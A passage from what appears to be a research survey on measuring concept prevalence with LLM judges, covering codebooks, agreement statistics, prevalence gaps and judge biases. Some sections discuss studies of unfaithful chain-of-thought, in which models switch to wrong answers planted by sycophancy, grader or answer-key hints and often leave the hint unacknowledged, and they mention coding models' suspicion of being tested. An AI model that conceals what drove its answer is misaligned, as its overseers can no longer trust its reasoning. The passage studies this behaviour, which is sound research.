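A judge labels one unit at a time, so the team defines the unit before writing the prompt. It also decides how much context to show the judge. Ahtisham and colleagues showed their judges each tutor message with the student's preceding message and the tutor's previous one, because a question like "What next?" can serve different purposes in different exchanges. But in concept counts, a judge that sees the transcript as well as the explanation may mark "takes the situation for a test" because the transcript looks like a test, even if the explanation doesn't mention one. Without the transcript, the judge can only code what the explanation says.

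The codebook needs examples of near misses as well as clear cases. Ahtisham and colleagues read tutoring sessions to find recurring moves, wrote inclusion and exclusion rules with near-miss examples, and then aligned the categories with theories of teaching. If the concept being coded is suspicion of a test, the obvious near miss is a description of a benchmark-like format. People and the judge should work from the same codebook, as they did in the study by Alnasser and colleagues, because otherwise a disagreement may only reflect different instructions.

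The judge can apply one category per call or several at once. Alnasser and colleagues coded four aspects of every reply: what happened to the original claim, who held authority, how the reply treated the user, and what support it offered. They used a separate prompt and call for each aspect, but the judge also labelled apologies in the call about how the reply treated the user. Separate calls keep the answer to one question from influencing the next, but they cost more. Coding ten categories separately in the 4.7 million explanations that Torrielli and colleagues generated would take 47 million calls.

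Ahtisham and colleagues instead had the judge choose the single best of eleven categories. This takes one call, but it makes the counts depend on each other. If the team adds a category, some texts will move into it and the other categories' shares will fall. The counts also leave out any second category that fits a text.

A fixed output format, such as JSON with a closed set of labels, lets a program read the results. Some replies will still break the format, and the team should report how many. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had one Qwen-family judge model score 1,152 explanations of each of four types. It returned readable scores for more than 90% of the explanations in each of three types, but for only 588 (51%) in the fourth, logical axioms. If a team drops unreadable replies, a comparison between types can partly reflect which explanations the judge could score.

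In the pilot that comes next, two people code perhaps 100 explanations without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. The codebook probably needs a clearer rule where the people disagree, and the prompt probably needs work where they agree but the judge differs. The prompt's wording can change a count a great deal. Karr and colleagues tried three prompts with a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the label "not in my backyard" (NIMBY), meaning opposition to having housing or services for homeless people nearby. The model overstated the label's share by 37.5, 10.2 and 39.8 percentage points with the three prompts, respectively.

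After the last revision, the team freezes the codebook, the prompt and the model version. It then tests the judge on a fresh sample, which people also code blind. For a rare category the sample must be large. If 3% of explanations belong to the category, a random sample of 300 will contain only about nine of them. If the team drew the sample at random from the explanations to be counted, it can also use the sample to correct the final count.

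### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two coders label the same 1,000 explanations for one category:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Coder A: no | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both coders. Here it is (10 + 950) / 1,000, or 96%. Two coders who each marked 3% of the explanations at random would also agree on most of them, because both would nearly always say no.

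Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *pₑ* is the product of the two coders' shares for each label, summed over all labels. In the example, this is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.942, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or 0.31.

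Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels among the items. In the example this gives 1 − 0.040 / 0.058, which is also 0.31. Alpha works with more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales. On an ordered scale, it can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For *q* categories, where *πₖ* is the average share that the coders give to category *k*:

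AC1 = (*pₒ* − *pₑ′*) / (1 − *pₑ′*), with *pₑ′* = Σₖ *πₖ*(1 − *πₖ*) / (*q* − 1)

With two categories, *pₑ′* is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) = 0.96. The two coefficients differ so much because they are based on different explanations of the many shared noes. Kappa rests on the assumption that coders who guess would still say no 97% of the time, so most of the agreement counts as luck. AC1 is based on the idea that when nearly all labels are the same, most items were easy and the coders seldom had to guess.

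Neither coefficient is enough for a rare category. In the example, AC1 is 0.96, yet when one coder says yes, the other agrees only a third of the time. A low kappa doesn't prove that a coder is poor, because kappa also depends on how common the category is. Compared with perfect labels, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 would have a kappa of 0.88 if the category applied to 30% of items, 0.61 at 3% and 0.05 at 0.1%. A team that adds extra items from the rare category to its test sample will get a higher kappa from the same judge unless it weights the sample back to the category's true share.

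Percent agreement has the opposite weakness, since it can stay high even when coders recognise a rare concept poorly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a grader for evaluation awareness that had 97% agreement, but this figure is hard to interpret without the number of positives in the sample. The simplest remedy is to publish the table of yes and no labels, so that readers can calculate every coefficient and both totals.

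### Agreement on items and accuracy of the total

Both coders in the example report a share of exactly 3%, although they mostly mark different explanations. Let *b* be the number of items that only coder A marks, *c* the number that only coder B marks, and *n* the number of items. Then:

agreement = 1 − (*b* + *c*) / *n*

difference between the coders' shares = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Disagreements in opposite directions add up in the first formula and cancel in the second. Agreement on items and accuracy of the total are therefore different properties, and either can be good when the other is bad. The table compares the original example with two variations:

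| Both yes | A alone | B alone | Neither | Agreement | κ | AC1 | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 950 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 | 3% | 3% |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 940 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 | 3% | 3% |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 940 | 97% | 0.65 | 0.97 | 3% | 6% |

In the second row, the coders do not agree on any member, but their totals match and AC1 is still 0.94. In the third row, all three measures of agreement are highest, but coder B reports twice the share coder A does. If coder A is right, a team that chose its judge by kappa would choose the judge with the wrong total.

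Matching totals don't prove that either total is correct, since both coders may make the same kind of mistake. A judge can also agree closely with a correct coder and still get the total wrong. The judge with a kappa of 0.61 reports nearly twice the true share of 3%, even though 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale that Ahtisham and colleagues cite.

Karr and colleagues make the same case with real data. Three trained annotators coded 1,698 texts for 16 labels, and a text received a label when at least two of them assigned it. Six language models then coded the same texts. The researchers scored each model on F1, which combines misses and false positives into one score, and on the prevalence gap, which is the share of texts the model gave a label minus the share the annotators gave it.

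All six models overstated the share of NIMBY texts, by an average of 11.5 percentage points, and understated the share of factual claims, by an average of 30.5 points. The annotated set appears to contain 42 NIMBY texts, or 2.5%, so the average model reported a share of about 14%. A city council relying on such a count would think its residents were far more hostile to shelters than they were. F1 scores were only a weak indicator of this error. Qwen 2.5 7B's average F1 was about 10 points lower than GPT-4.1's, but it overstated the NIMBY share by 27.4 points, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4.1.

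A small prevalence gap can also be misleading. Phi-4 Mini had one of the lowest average F1 scores, but its gap for "harmful generalization" was 0.0 because its false positives and misses cancelled out. The annotators disagreed most about factual claims when they coded council speech, so part of the 30.5-point gap for that label may come from an unclear definition. Karr and colleagues recommend reporting prevalence gaps beside F1 and remeasuring them regularly.

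The image study by Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues contains a similar contrast. Two judge models scored 3,504 explanations from 1 to 5. For how well an explanation singled out the features that distinguish one class from another, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship, and their averages differed by 0.42 points. For the accuracy of stated numbers, their averages were closer, differing by 0.15 points, but the correlation was 0.17, so the judges agreed less about how individual explanations ranked.

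### Human agreement as a benchmark

Researchers often evaluate an LLM judge by whether it agrees with a person as well as a second person does. If two people each label 90% of yes-or-no items correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of the items (0.9² + 0.1²). A judge with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would also match each of them on 82%, and a perfect judge would match each on 90%. A judge can therefore exceed human agreement by being more accurate than the people or by sharing one person's habits, and the agreement figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

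Alnasser and colleagues collected 32,340 replies from 14 models and used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to code all of them. One expert coded a sample of 320, and a second coded 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The hardest aspect to code was whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the original claim. Kappa for this aspect was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts, so the judge looks about as reliable as a second person.

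The experts gave the same label to 69 of the 100 replies, and the judge matched that label on only 31 of the 69 (44.9%). On the full sample, it matched the first expert 70.9% of the time. A judge would normally do better on the replies where the experts agree, since these should be the clearest cases. Kappa summarises how often two coders agree but doesn't show which items they agree on, so similar kappas can come from very different patterns of error.

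Alnasser and colleagues attribute the problem to the difficulty of telling degrees of revision apart. When they merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge matched the experts' shared label in 85.2% of cases, and kappa rose to 0.67 both between the judge and the first expert and between the experts. The judge labeled 65.0% of all replies "maintained" and 18.4% "modified". The evidence supports the combined figure of 83.4% better than either separate figure.

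An average over several categories can hide such a weakness. A second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had the same average kappa as Llama, 0.67, but only 0.40 on what happened to the claim. It did better than Llama on how the reply treated the user and what support the reply offered, so the best judge can differ by category.

The tutoring study suggests which categories are likely to be hard. Three language models coded 1,881 messages from 30 mathematics sessions. Kappa was above 0.60 for praise and emotional support, which tutors express in familiar phrases such as "Great job!", and between 0.30 and 0.50 for correcting errors and giving explanations. It was often below 0.20 for prompting, restating a student's idea and probing their thinking, because the coder has to infer what the tutor was trying to do. Among concepts in explanations, the name of a language is probably easy to code, like praise,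 while suspicion of a test is probably harder.

The reference labels in this study depended partly on Gemini, one of the three models tested. One researcher and Gemini each coded every message. They disagreed on 501 messages, and a reviewer who didn't know which label came from the person chose between the two. No second person checked the 1,380 messages on which they agreed. Ahtisham and colleagues found no sign that this procedure favoured Gemini, which did not clearly outperform the other two models. It could still have favoured all three if language models tend to make the same mistakes.

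Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues provide the most relevant check for model explanations, though they use "concept counting" differently, to mean whether the numbers stated in an explanation match the image (for example, whether a flower described as having five petals has five). Three researchers scored 192 explanations on nine qualities, with two scoring each explanation, and compared their average scores with an LLM judge's. The rank correlation was above 0.60 for six qualities but only 0.23 for concept counting, the lowest of the nine.

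Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues write that people also found concept counting hard to apply consistently. They don't give a figure for agreement between people because the way they had divided the explanations would have made it hard to interpret. Without that figure, it's hard to tell whether the 0.23 reflects a problem with the definition, which would also lower agreement between the two people, or a problem with the judge.

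Some correlations in the study are low because the scores varied little. For conciseness, most explanations scored close to 5. The correlation between the judge's scores and the people's was only 0.50, even though they differed by just 0.2 points on average, less than for any other quality. Kappa can likewise be low for a rare category even when coders agree on most items.

### Judges that agree with one another

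Comparing LLM judges with each other costs much less than comparing them with people, but judges can share mistakes. In the homelessness study, at least three of the six models wrongly assigned NIMBY to the same text in 117 cases, nearly three times the apparent number of true NIMBY texts. These texts were more likely than correctly rejected ones to mention housing or homelessness (90% against 72%) and to contain a question mark (33% against 10%). The models seem to have treated talk about housing as opposition to it. Requiring three models to agree would not remove an error they all make for the same reason.

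Li and colleagues compared judges' labels with labels derived from the activations of the model under study. They read the model's probability for the correct answer from its activations at each step of its written reasoning, and checked whether the text had already stated that answer. They then sorted the mismatches into five categories. In "premature convergence", the activations favour the answer at least two steps before the text states it. In "confabulated steps", the text and the activations still don't match, but the answer's probability hardly changes from one step to the next. "Confabulated" here describes timing and doesn't mean that a step contains a false claim.

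Three LLM judges sorted 300 cases into the five categories, using the reasoning text and a summary of signals from the analysis. Any two of them agreed on about 80% of the cases. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.78 by AC1 but only 0.36 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders. The two differ because 82% of all the labels were "premature convergence". Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is 68%, the rate expected if the judges assigned labels at random in these proportions, while AC1's estimate is only 8%. Li and colleagues treat AC1 as the main result because kappa is low when one label dominates. AC1 is a reasonable measure of overall consistency here, but it provides little evidence that the judges could recognise the other four categories.

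The judges' majority label matched the activation-based label in only 24% of cases. A judge that always answered "premature convergence" would have matched 20% if the sample contained equal numbers of all five categories. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer looks like ordinary deliberation, so judges reading the text can't recognise it.

However, the judges gave one label to a whole piece of reasoning, while the activation-based analysis labelled single steps. "Confabulated steps" made up 58% of that analysis's detections. A model can commit to its answer early once and then produce dozens of such steps in the same piece of reasoning, so both labels can be correct. The researchers acknowledge this difference. A cleaner test would have the judges label the same single steps. The activation-based labels also depend on chosen thresholds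 and are an imperfect reference. Even so, the result shows that coders can label text consistently while their labels match measurements of the model poorly, and agreement between coders can't reveal that mismatch.

### Noise or ambiguity

Researchers disagree about what to do when careful coders give different labels. Some assume that each item has a correct label and treat disagreement as noise, because coders get tired, misread or forget a rule. They think a team should remove these mistakes by voting, adjudication or a second pass. Others think disagreement can show that a category is ambiguous, in which case a single "correct" label hides ambiguity in the text or the codebook.

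The tutoring study has evidence for both views. Ahtisham and colleagues had each judge check its first label against the codebook and either keep or revise it. Average kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.64, so many of the first labels were probably careless errors. When a different model did the checking, the average was 0.44, and some pairings made agreement worse. But even after checking, agreement stayed low for prompting and for restating a student's idea, which the researchers attribute to ambiguous categories. The reviewer's decisions in the 501 disputes also fit that explanation, with 53% favoring Gemini and 47% favoring the person. If most of the categories had been clear and one coder had been less careful, the reviewer would probably have favored the other coder by a wider margin.

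Li and colleagues suggest that coders who chose different labels could both have been right, because 68.4% of mismatched steps in one check met the criteria for more than one category. A later analysis of 12,004 cases found less overlap, with 73.1% meeting only one criterion strongly enough to count. They explain that the first figure came from the most severe cases. But two of the categories were nearly redundant, with a correlation of 0.94 between their strengths, and they suggest merging them.

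A team can gather evidence on which view fits its own category by having each coder label the same explanations again after a few weeks. If coders often change their own labels, much of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their own labels but differ consistently from each other, they are probably applying different definitions. Disagreements that fall mostly between two neighbouring categories, such as "maintained" and "modified", also suggest that the boundary between them is unclear.

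A team that treats disagreement between coders as noise publishes one share based on the adjudicated labels, uses those labels to correct the judge's count, and reports the agreement from before adjudication. A team that considers the category ambiguous should show how the count depends on the definition. Suppose three people code 1,000 explanations for a concept. All three find it in 30, exactly two find it in 40, and exactly one finds it in 80. The share is 3% if the team requires unanimity, 7% by majority vote, and 15% if one yes is enough.

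Karr and colleagues call their annotations soft labels, meaning labels that preserve disagreement, but they score by majority vote, so a text with two votes out of three counts the same as one with three. Averaging the votes instead would give disputed cases partial weight without letting one coder decide them, and would yield 8.3% in the example. The team can also publish some of the disputed explanations to show readers where the boundary lies. If a concept is about twice as common in test transcripts as in ordinary ones under all of these rules, the team can report that comparison with more confidence than any single percentage.

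## Same texts, different coders and definitions

Two coders can each follow a rule carefully and still report very different shares, because their rules differ. The difference is hard to see when both use the same category name. In research on chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, that name is often "faithful", meaning that the chain acknowledges what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three coders for this category over the same 10,276 chains and got three different results.

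### Three coders on 10,276 chains of thought

The chains come from an experiment that Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, a companion paper. Twelve models from nine families answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer:

- A sycophancy hint cited a Stanford professor who believed in the wrong answer.
- A consistency hint told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation.
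- A metadata hint placed the answer in tags that looked like part of the dataset.
- A grader hint stated which answer an automated grading system expected.
- An unethical hint attributed the answer to unauthorized access to the answer key.

Young kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The coders then decided whether each chain acknowledged the hint.

The first coder was a set of 38 regular expressions (regex), search patterns that work like a flexible word list. It marked chains that contained phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second coder, the pipeline, accepted every chain that the regex matched and sent the rest to a panel of three LLM judges, which decided by majority. The third was a single LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which coded all the chains independently.

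The regex coder put 74.4% of the chains into the category, the pipeline 82.6% and the single judge 69.7%. For individual models, the pipeline and the judge differed by between 2.6 and 30.6 percentage points:

| Model | Pipeline minus judge | Pipeline (rank) | Judge (rank) | Regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +30.6 | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) | 97.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | +23.3 | 80.2% (7th) | 56.9% (10th) | 70.9% |
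| Step-3.5-Flash | +20.7 | 96.0% (3rd) | 75.3% (4th) | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +20.0 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) | 91.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +18.1 | 91.2% (6th) | 73.1% (6th) | 85.5% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | +12.3 | 75.1% (8th) | 62.8% (8th) | 67.6% |
| QwQ-32B | +10.2 | 66.5% (11th) | 56.3% (11th) | 55.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +9.8 | 94.7% (5th) | 84.9% (2nd) | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | +7.7 | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) | 94.4% |
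| Nemotron-Nano-9B | +6.5 | 67.4% (10th) | 60.9% (9th) | 37.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | −2.6 | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) | 26.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −9.1 | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) | 66.5% |

The pipeline's and the judge's faithfulness rankings are fairly similar overall, but they differ on which model comes first. The rank correlation is 0.67, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.16 to 0.90) because there are only 12 models. Two models account for most of the difference. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first according to the pipeline and seventh according to the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth according to the pipeline and third according to the judge. Without these two models, the correlation would be 0.93.

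The results also depend heavily on the type of hint:

| Hint | Chains | Pipeline | Judge | Marked only by pipeline | Marked only by judge | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

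Over all the chains, the pipeline and the judge agreed on 73.1% of labels, with a kappa of 0.28. Young used McNemar's test to check whether the two totals differ by more than chance would produce. It uses only the disputed items. If *b* is the number that only one coder marks and *c* the number that only the other marks, the statistic is:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

For sycophancy hints this is (883 − 2)² / 885, or 877, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Even for grader hints it is 12.7. The two coders disagree on 543 of the 2,829 chains with grader hints (19%), but most of these disagreements cancel out, so the shares differ by only 2.9 points. Young concludes that the choice of coder hardly matters for grader hints, which is true of the share but not of the individual chains.

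The regex total is less certain than the other two. Young's regex rates for the five types of hint average about 82% when weighted by the number of chains, but the overall figure is 74.4%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Suppose a chain of thought notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and concludes that B is correct. The regex coder counts this chain because it mentions the professor. The judge's prompt limits the count to chains in which the hint is "load-bearing", meaning that the chain depends on it to reach the answer. The judge classifies the professor's suggestion as incidental and leaves the chain out. Young argues that "mentions the hint" and "relies on the hint" are different categories, though both are called "faithful".

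Both categories are useful. Someone monitoring a model for outside influence may need only a mention to prompt a closer look. A researcher who wants to know whether the model admits why it chose B needs the narrower category. In this example, the model had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so its claim to have worked out B independently is doubtful.

For sycophancy hints, the pipeline accepted 1,095 of the 1,097 chains that the judge accepted, so the narrower category lies almost entirely inside the broader one. Kappa is only 0.06, but it can't exceed 0.064 when the pipeline accepts 97.3% of chains and the judge accepts 53.9%. The low value reflects this difference in breadth and is almost no evidence of careless coding.

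The pipeline counts every chain that matches the regex, and the panel applies the load-bearing rule to the rest. The pipeline's category is therefore "uses a listed phrase, or relies on the hint without using one", so it doesn't cleanly measure either of the two categories. A chain that merely mentions the professor counts only if its wording is on the list. Because the panel can only add chains, the pipeline's share can't be lower than the regex coder's.

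Coders sometimes disagree even when they use the same definition. The pipeline rejected 1,791 chains because the regex found nothing and the panel's majority decided that the hint was not load-bearing. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 722 of them, or 40%, although Young gave it the same load-bearing prompt as the panel. The panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each chain, so it may have missed some later references to the hint, which could explain some of these cases. The rest are disagreements between LLM judges about how to apply the same rule. Young attributes the gap between coders to their different definitions and not to measurement error, but these cases suggest that both contribute.

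Results from different papers are even harder to compare. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's data. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the coder.

Young recommends publishing the full judge prompt and reporting a range from at least two coders, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. A second coder is affordable, since the single judge cost $48.99 for the whole dataset. But this range isn't a confidence interval for one quantity, and another reasonable definition could give a result outside it. Reporting each share under its own name, for example "mentions the hint" and "relies on the hint", is clearer.

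### What a definition has to settle

How broadly a category is defined matters just as much for explanations of activations. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 explanations state that the model suspects a test, another 90 say that the text looks like a benchmark, and another 60 mention testing in some other connection. A category called "evaluation" could cover 3%, 12% or 18% of the explanations, depending on which of these groups the codebook includes. Each broader definition includes the narrower ones, so readers can't add the three shares together.

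When concepts are nested, an explanation that belongs to the narrower category also belongs to the broader one. For example, an explanation about a Russian-speaking user belongs to "foreign languages". But a rule that treats any overlap as a match would also wrongly count an explanation that mentions only foreign languages as "Russian".

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use such a rule in *SAEVerbalizer*. They trained a verbalizer to write short labels for sparse autoencoder features from the features' directions alone, without example texts. An LLM judge then compared each new label with an existing one from Neuronpedia, an online collection of feature labels. They instructed the judge to accept the new label if the two were synonymous, overlapped strongly or had a strong direct association, or if one was a subset of the other.

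The table below applies three increasingly generous rules to five pairs. The first three pairs are from the paper, where they were selected to show differences in focus. The new labels in the last two rows are invented.

| Existing label | New label | Same meaning | Also subset or superset | Also associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gu followed by letters or syllables" | "gu- prefix" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
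| "lasting, enduring, eternal states" | "forever" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "energetic social activities and atmospheres" | "lively atmosphere" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "deadlines and timeframes" | "project managers" | No | No | Yes |
| "river names and descriptions" | "coffee" | No | No | No |
| Match rate | | 20% | 60% | 80% |

With their most generous rule, Meng and colleagues report match rates of 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% on the three test sets for their best verbalizer. Before training, the same model scored at most 2.5%, so the rule rejects unrelated labels. It is worse at detecting vague ones, because an umbrella term such as "important words" can pass as a superset of almost anything. Meng and colleagues instructed their judge to be wary of such terms when they selected labels for training, but the match rule has no such instruction.

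The match rule is reasonable for checking whether a verbalizer found roughly the right subject, but it would be unsuitable for counting concepts, because a label that mentions project managers could count as "deadlines". A codebook for counting should accept concepts narrower than the category, reject broader ones, and list any associated ideas that qualify.

A codebook must also specify whether a text can have more than one label. Suppose 200 of 1,000 explanations concern programming, 100 concern testing, and 60 of these concern both. If several labels are allowed, the share is 20% for programming and 10% for testing. If the judge must choose one label, the share for testing can be from 4% to 10%, depending on how it labels the 60 mixed cases. A rule for choosing the main subject makes the result reproducible, but the count then measures how often testing is the main subject rather than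 how often it occurs.

The threshold is the amount of evidence required. A codebook for suspicion of a test could count "this may be a test" or require a firmer statement. In the last stage of their filter, Meng and colleagues required a label to fit at least 87.5% of a feature's example texts (for example, at least seven of eight texts).

A team can soften such a cutoff by using ordered levels, for example "no suspicion", "possible", "probable" and "certain". *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides errors on such a scale into boundary errors, which are one level away from the correct label, and conceptual errors, which are at least two levels away. Confusing "possible" with "probable" does not change a count of all explanations with any suspicion, but confusing "no suspicion" with either of them does. Whether a boundary error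 changes the count therefore depends on which levels the team combines.

Xu and colleagues also estimate how much of a judge's error comes from ambiguity in the task. They have people who did not help to establish the correct labels code a sample. If *H* is the people's rate of boundary errors and *M* is the judge's, they attribute this part of the judge's errors to the task:

task-related error = *M* × *H* / (*H* + *M*)

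With *H* at 10% and *M* at 20%, the formula attributes 6.7 points to the task and 13.3 to the judge. If both rates were 20%, it would still attribute half of the judge's errors to the judge, even though the judge did no worse than the people. The result works better as a convention for comparing tasks than as a measurement of how much a better judge could reduce errors.

Finally, coders need a category for texts that don't fit the others. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features and found no coherent pattern in the activating texts of 155. A coder without an "unclear" option would have to assign these features to some concept. As with claims that clustering leaves unassigned, the team should keep such features in the denominator. It helps to separate "other", for a clear concept that the codebook doesn't list, from "unclear", for a text that the coder can't interpret. A large "unclear"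 group suggests poor explanations rather than missing categories.

### How an LLM judge can depart from the definition

An LLM coder may not follow even a precise codebook. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) investigates whether LLM coders use the researcher's definitions or ones they have internalized. A team can test this by replacing a category's name with a neutral code, such as "category 4", and leaving the definition unchanged. If many labels change, the coder was relying on the name.

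**Leniency.** Some judges accept borderline cases more readily than others. All six models in the homelessness study by Karr and colleagues overcounted opposition to nearby housing. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 40% of the chains that Young's panel had rejected, which is a difference in leniency, but there are no human labels to show which was right. Leniency can also vary by subject. Among chains the pipeline rejected, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 49% for metadata hints but only 2 of 56 for sycophancy hints, so one overall correction would be wrong for both.

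Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a count substantially, as the three prompts in the homelessness study did. Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that rewording a prompt or switching judges can reverse rankings, and that standard confidence intervals don't account for this variation.

Suppose five reasonable prompts give shares of 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 8% on the same 10,000 explanations. If a paper published the middle result and treated the explanations as independent, its interval would be 6% plus or minus 0.5 points. The standard deviation between prompts is 1.6 points, so an interval that allowed for the choice of prompt would be about six times as wide. Coding more explanations would narrow the published interval but wouldn't reduce the spread between prompts, so the published interval would become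 more misleading as the dataset grew.

**Order of the categories.** Xu and colleagues describe how language models tend to favour options that come early in a list. Suppose a judge assigns 5% of texts to the first category regardless of what they say, and codes the rest correctly. If that category's true share is 3%, the judge will report 7.9%. Shuffling ten categories at random for each text would spread the error across them without removing it. Each category would receive about 0.5% of texts regardless of content, and the judge would report 3.4%. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category avoids the list, although the judge could still favour one of the two answers.

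According to Xu and colleagues, models also tend to prefer longer text, probably because human raters rewarded longer answers during training. Young expects this to matter less for yes-or-no coding than when a judge chooses between two texts. Such a preference is hard to separate from the fact that longer texts contain more that could qualify. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He interprets the gap as models suppressing the acknowledgment. Short answers also have less room for an acknowledgment, so a fair comparison would use passages of similar length.

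A judge might favor its own model family by reading ambiguous wording more generously when the text resembles its own. This can't explain the gaps in Young's study, because none of his four judge models came from a family that wrote the chains. It is more likely to affect counts of NLA explanations, since the verbalizers for Claude learned their style from summaries that Claude wrote. To test for it, a team can have judges from two families code explanations from each family's verbalizer, then compare the results with human labels. A generally lenient judge would overcount for both verbalizers, while one with a family preference would overcount mainly for its own family's.

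A judge that has been told about a hint may infer a reference to it from context. In another of Young's examples, a chain states that answer D best fits "the expected format", and the judge treated this as an implicit reference to a metadata hint. The judge's prompt had named the type of hint and the answer it favoured. A reader without that information might have seen only a remark about formatting. Young's experiment also produced 5,976 answers to questions without hints, which could serve as a control. Any metadata hint that a judge with the same prompt found in the reasoning behind those answers would be a false positive. Similarly, a team counting explanations that express suspicion of a test can pair explanations with the wrong transcripts and check whether the labels follow the explanation or the transcript.

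### Reasonable choices and wrong conclusions

These choices matter most when they change a study's conclusion. "LLM hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of how researchers configured an LLM coder, whether by accident or on purpose. The study that introduced the term is the one cited earlier for its test of correction methods. It replicated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

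The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. They ran every comparison once with human labels and once with each set of LLM labels, and treated the human result as correct. An LLM result was wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. In calculating the overall risk of a wrong result, they gave equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

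On average across tasks and prompts, the best model, GPT-4o, led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time, and the worst, a Llama model with one billion parameters, did so 50% of the time. For hypotheses where there was no real difference, GPT-4o produced a false one in 26% of cases. Where there was a real difference, it missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Even when GPT-4o got the direction right, its estimate of the size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

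Random labels produced false differences only 8% of the time, although they missed 93% of the real ones. GPT-4o produced false differences more often, which suggests that its error rates, unlike those of random labels, differed between the groups.

A dishonest researcher could pick whichever combination of model and prompt gives the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. For 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. These figures are high partly because each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, but even the seven best models alone could produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases.

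The researchers also looked for predictors of errors, but their statistical model explained only 15% of the variation. Of that 15%, 57% came from whether there was a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold, and 8% from the coder's F1 score. When the human labels gave a result just short of significance, the risk of a false difference approached 70%. Some of these errors are unsurprising, because a few changed labels can move a borderline result across the threshold. But errors were also common far from the threshold, and in one task a coder with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

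The type of prompt explained almost nothing, but this is compatible with the large effects of wording. The analysis compared broad types, such as prompts with and without examples, and neither of these was consistently much safer. Individual wordings could still change individual results. If a better prompt helped by raising accuracy, the analysis attributed that benefit to the F1 score.

High agreement between people didn't predict a low risk either, but this comparison was weak. The researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so most tasks with a known agreement score had a score of exactly 1.

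Human labels gave the best protection against the risk of finding a false difference. Using human labels where they existed and the LLM's labels elsewhere, without further correction, left that risk at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it considerably. But these corrections missed more real differences, and the combined risk of missing or reversing one was up to 60 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected mix of labels.

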